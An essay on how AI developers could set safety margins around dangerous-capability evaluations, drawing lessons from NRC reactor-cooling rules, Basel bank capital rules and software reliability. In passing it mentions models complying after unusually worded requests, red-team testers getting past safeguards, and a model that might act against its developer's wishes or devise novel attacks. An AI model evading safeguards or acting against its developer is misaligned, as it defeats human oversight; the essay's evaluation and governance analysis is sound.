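A bridge builder can guard against heavy loads by using a thicker beam than the calculations call for. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually fails because of a particular combination of events that nobody thought of, not because of too much of some identifiable stress. The engineer may therefore have nothing to which a margin can be added. An AI model can be similar, since it may refuse or fail hundreds of requests and then succeed when someone words the request in an unusual way.

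Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can rarely demonstrate such reliability.

AI developers' thresholds are usually much less demanding than one in a billion. Showing a success rate below 5% takes 59 failed attempts in a row, which is quite feasible to test. But Littlewood and Strigini also warn that test results predict reliability only if the tests resemble actual use. For dangerous capabilities, a mismatch between tests and actual use is usually the more serious problem, and running more attempts doesn't fix it.

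### Reactors and stacked assumptions

A nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system has to protect the core if a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes. Instead of testing this by breaking a pipe in a working power station, plant owners calculate how hot the metal tubes around the fuel would get. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, sets the limit at 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.

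Owners originally had to make pessimistic assumptions throughout this calculation. For example, they had to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power. The NRC (1999) explained that the extra 2% allowed for uncertainties such as instrument error. That margin is sensible because engineers know roughly how wrong their instruments can be. But together, the many cautious assumptions led to calculated temperatures far above those later research supported.

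In 1988, the NRC began to accept a realistic estimate with a stated uncertainty instead. The condition is roughly

E + u ≤ 2,200°F,

where E is the realistic estimate of the highest temperature and u is an allowance for uncertainty. The saving can be large. Suppose five independent errors could each add 100°F. An owner who assumed the worst about all of them would add 500°F, while combining them as independent errors would add about 224°F. AI developers face the same choice when they decide whether to multiply their error factors or combine them.

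The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that the old method restricted some reactors unnecessarily and raised the cost of electricity. The method also gave an inaccurate picture of what would happen in an accident, which could lead to worse cooling systems and operating procedures. This second problem is more interesting for AI because it means that too much caution in a calculation can reduce safety. Similarly, a developer that assumes every model is equally dangerous will find it hard to decide which safeguards to build first.

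The NRC considered adding a further explicit margin but decided this would defeat the purpose of a realistic estimate. Most commenters on the question thought the uncertainty allowance already provided enough caution. The NRC's advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), noted that the 2,200°F limit would stay. Owners could also keep using the old method, and the NRC still offered both options in 2000.

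Under the reform, owners had to report errors in their calculations promptly if the total effect was more than 50°F. Errors in opposite directions were added together rather than cancelled out, so an error of 40°F upwards and another of 40°F downwards counted as 80°F. The NRC reasoned that a large error in either direction could mean that something was wrong with the whole calculation. AI evaluators could use a similar rule. If one fault in a test overstates a model's ability and another understates it, the developer has less reason to trust the score, even if the two faults nearly cancel out.

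The NRC relaxed its assumptions only after extensive research on how the cooling systems behave. AI developers don't have comparable research on the elicitation gap, so they can't yet estimate u reliably. Anthropic has replaced some fixed test limits with an overall argument about risk, which resembles the NRC's move to realistic estimates. But the nuclear reform also required a stated uncertainty, and adopting realistic estimates without one would omit the more cautious part of the reform.

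### Loans that almost never default

Banks have a similar problem with their safest borrowers. The international Basel rules require banks to hold capital to absorb possible losses, and allow many of them to use their own estimates of how likely each borrower is to default. A lower estimate generally means less capital, so the bank benefits from estimating low. For very safe borrowers, it may have no defaults on record, so a simple average would give a default rate of zero.

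Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed a more cautious estimate of the default probability. If none of n borrowers has defaulted, the bank uses the 95% upper bound, about 3/n, which is the same as the bound for n failed attempts in a row.

Suppose a bank has 300 fairly safe borrowers and 500 even safer ones, and none of them defaults in a year. The upper bound on the first group's default rate is about 1%. For the safer group, the bank can count all 800 borrowers, because that group should default no more often than the first. This lowers the safer group's upper bound to about 0.4%.

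The bank can share evidence between the groups only because it is confident about which is safer. A stronger AI model may succeed at a task where a weaker one fails, so a developer can't similarly use the weaker model's failure to show that the stronger one lacks a dangerous capability.

The formula also treats defaults as independent, although a recession can cause many at once. If each year independently has a 10% chance of a recession, there is a 59% chance that five years of records include none. A lender could then learn little about defaults in a recession, even from thousands of loans. Similarly, a thousand attempts with one set of tools provide little evidence of what a model could do with another.

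The Basel rules also require banks to add a margin of conservatism that reflects the likely range of errors, and to use a larger margin when the data or methods are worse. In its guidance, the European Banking Authority also tells banks to keep this margin separate from their best estimate and to plan to fix the underlying defects. The margin should therefore shrink as the evidence improves, and a bank can't add one and leave the poor data alone.

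Staff independent of those granting the loans must oversee the rating system, and banks must regularly validate their estimates against actual defaults. Supervisors also approve the models. The current Basel rules require banks to assume a default rate of at least 0.05% for corporate borrowers, even if their own estimates are lower.

This system suits banks because some borrowers eventually default, and a bank can survive a few unexpected losses while it corrects its estimates. It is harder to apply to catastrophic risks from AI, because validators can't wait for disasters to find out whether the margin was large enough.

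### Three objections to margins in AI

One objection is that large margins cause false alarms. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Suppose two models in every hundred are dangerous, and an evaluation flags both, along with ten safe ones. About 17% of the alarms are genuine. If a larger margin raises the number of false alarms to 40, only about 5% of all alarms are genuine, and executives may start to ignore them.

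Cautious assumptions can compound in AI risk estimates, as they did in reactor calculations. Clymer's estimate multiplies the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a successful attack. If experts double all three figures to be safe, the estimated risk is eight times as high.

This is a good objection to a large margin if crossing it leads straight to severe restrictions. It is less persuasive if an early alarm only leads to a more thorough test, as Raman and colleagues suggest for small improvements. Clymer and colleagues also accept caution, and their own safety case relies on conservative assumptions at almost every step. They want researchers to develop more reliable evaluations so that developers need less caution, which is also what the NRC did.

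Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a more fundamental objection. A test shows the least a model can do, so safeguards must go beyond what the test found, but nobody can be certain how far. In their view, a margin is therefore a guess about abilities that evaluators failed to measure. They don't think more thorough testing can solve this as long as evaluators judge models only by their behaviour.

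They allow an important exception for misuse by people. A developer doesn't need to know everything a model could do, only what attackers could get it to do. Evaluators may be able to get more out of the model than attackers if they have a version without refusals and can train it further, while the attackers have only the monitored public product. If evaluators bring out at least as much ability as attackers could, the test has already allowed for the attackers' methods, and the developer needs a much smaller margin.

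Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it, and evaluators may struggle to match a government's hackers or weapons experts. The approach is therefore most promising for assessing the risk from amateurs who use a well-protected model.

A safety margin can't replace a missing test for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Evaluators would have to find nearly everything the model could do, including things no human knows how to ask for. Further training can't fill the gap, because people can't write examples of a type of attack that nobody has discovered. Evaluators also have no attacker's ability to measure against, so they have no obvious way to choose a margin.

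The third objection leads to a stricter proposal. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, the main assumptions are:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task can't succeed at the dangerous one.
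- The evaluators have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. For example, the precursor must be necessary for the dangerous ability and must appear long enough before it for evaluators to notice. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators could stop development if a developer fails to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want development to stop unless experts judge the assumptions very likely to be true.

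Publishing the assumptions is a good idea. If a developer says its margin covers the elicitation gap, outside experts should be able to ask where the figure came from. The proposal also prevents a developer from treating a lack of evidence as a reason to continue.

However, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions. If applied strictly, their rule would immediately stop much frontier development, including work on harmless models. Some people would welcome that, but it would be a decision about how much uncertainty society should accept, and no capability test could show whether the decision was right.

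Raman and colleagues take the less drastic view that crossing a threshold doesn't always require an immediate halt and may instead call for stronger risk management. They also suggest that regulators prohibit particular uses where the risk is too uncertain. This approach seems reasonable when the danger is misuse of a model that its developer can monitor and withdraw. It is less convincing for a model that could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use, where restrictions on customers would come too late and a halt is much easier to defend.

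### Who chooses the size of the margin

A developer can shrink a margin more easily than it can change a test score, because somebody can repeat the test, whereas a margin for unknown errors has no correct value to check it against. Bova and colleagues describe how motivated reasoning can lead staff under a tight deadline to dismiss an early warning as a false positive, then work to justify the dismissal, perhaps with new tests.

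The other industries give the interested party less control.

| Field | Who sets the main limit | Can the interested party relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Aviation regulators | Not by itself |
| Nuclear reactors | NRC | Only if the NRC agrees |
| Bank loans | The bank estimates its margin, but the Basel rules set a minimum | In part, subject to validation and supervision |
| Frontier AI | Usually the developer | Usually, by changing its policy |

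The 2% allowance for reactor power shows how an interested party can still influence a safety margin. In 2000, the NRC moved to let owners use a smaller allowance if they could show that it still covered their instruments' errors. Travers (2000) wrote in *Final Rule* that the change would make small, cost-beneficial power increases easier. The New York Power Authority, a plant owner, had supported the proposal in a letter from Salmon (*Comments on Proposed Rulemaking*). The owner stood to gain, but it had to persuade the regulator, and better instruments could provide the evidence.

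Raman and colleagues likewise argue that companies shouldn't set AI thresholds alone. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set them. They also note that damage a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic for a poorer one, so even a well-meaning company may choose a margin that suits only some of the people at risk.

Clymer and colleagues apply a similar principle to the testers who attack a developer's safeguards. These testers should earn large sums for getting past the safeguards, and should have no shares in the company or any other incentive to fail. But experts also have to estimate the number of attackers and the harm they could do, and the final result depends heavily on these estimates. It would make sense to ban those experts from holding shares too.

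An independent evaluator would remove much of the bias from the choice of margin, but would still be guessing if there were no data. Let b be the bias in an estimate and s the typical random error that comes from poor evidence. The typical total error is then

√(b² + s²).

Suppose a developer's estimate has a bias of 10 percentage points and a random error of 20. The total error is about 22 points, and an independent evaluator with the same evidence would reduce it only to 20. If better tests had already cut the random error to 5 points, the independent evaluator would reduce the total from about 11 points to 5. An independent evaluator is therefore most valuable when there is some evidence to interpret.

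(This slightly undersells independence when data are poor. Random errors go both ways, while a developer's bias usually makes its models look safer, so across many models the bias will let more dangerous ones through.)

Outsiders can also be biased. A regulator that is blamed for disasters, but not for delaying useful products, may choose too large a margin. It may also hear mostly from the companies it regulates. Most of the general comments on the NRC's 1987 proposal came from the nuclear industry, where 19 commenters supported it. One anonymous insider objected that experts in the industry would be afraid to speak. The NRC understandably dismissed the comment because it gave no specifics, but people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to give many.

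Independent analysis gave the NRC better protection than public comments. The NRC wrote in the Federal Register that twenty years of experience had shown analysis with independent methods to be the most effective way to review a company's calculations. It was developing its own method of estimating uncertainty partly to check the methods companies submitted. Outside reviewers were generally favourable but noted that nobody had yet fully demonstrated the NRC's method, and some doubted that anyone could.

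An outside AI evaluator can similarly test a model with its own tools before seeing the developer's result. The difference between the two scores gives at least one observation of how large the error can be. In the o3-mini comparison, the scores differed by a factor of about three, which would make a 10% margin hard to defend.

Evaluators who work with several developers could also retest older models with new tools to measure how much scores rise. This could give them a larger record than any single developer has, since a developer might have only a few suitable models. A developer might also prefer not to publish its worst results.

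Even this record wouldn't help with dangers that no test observes, such as a new type of attack that only the model could devise. An independent evaluator could choose a number, but readers might trust it more than it deserved because the evaluator was independent. The evaluator would do better to report that no number has any support and to explain what evidence would change that.
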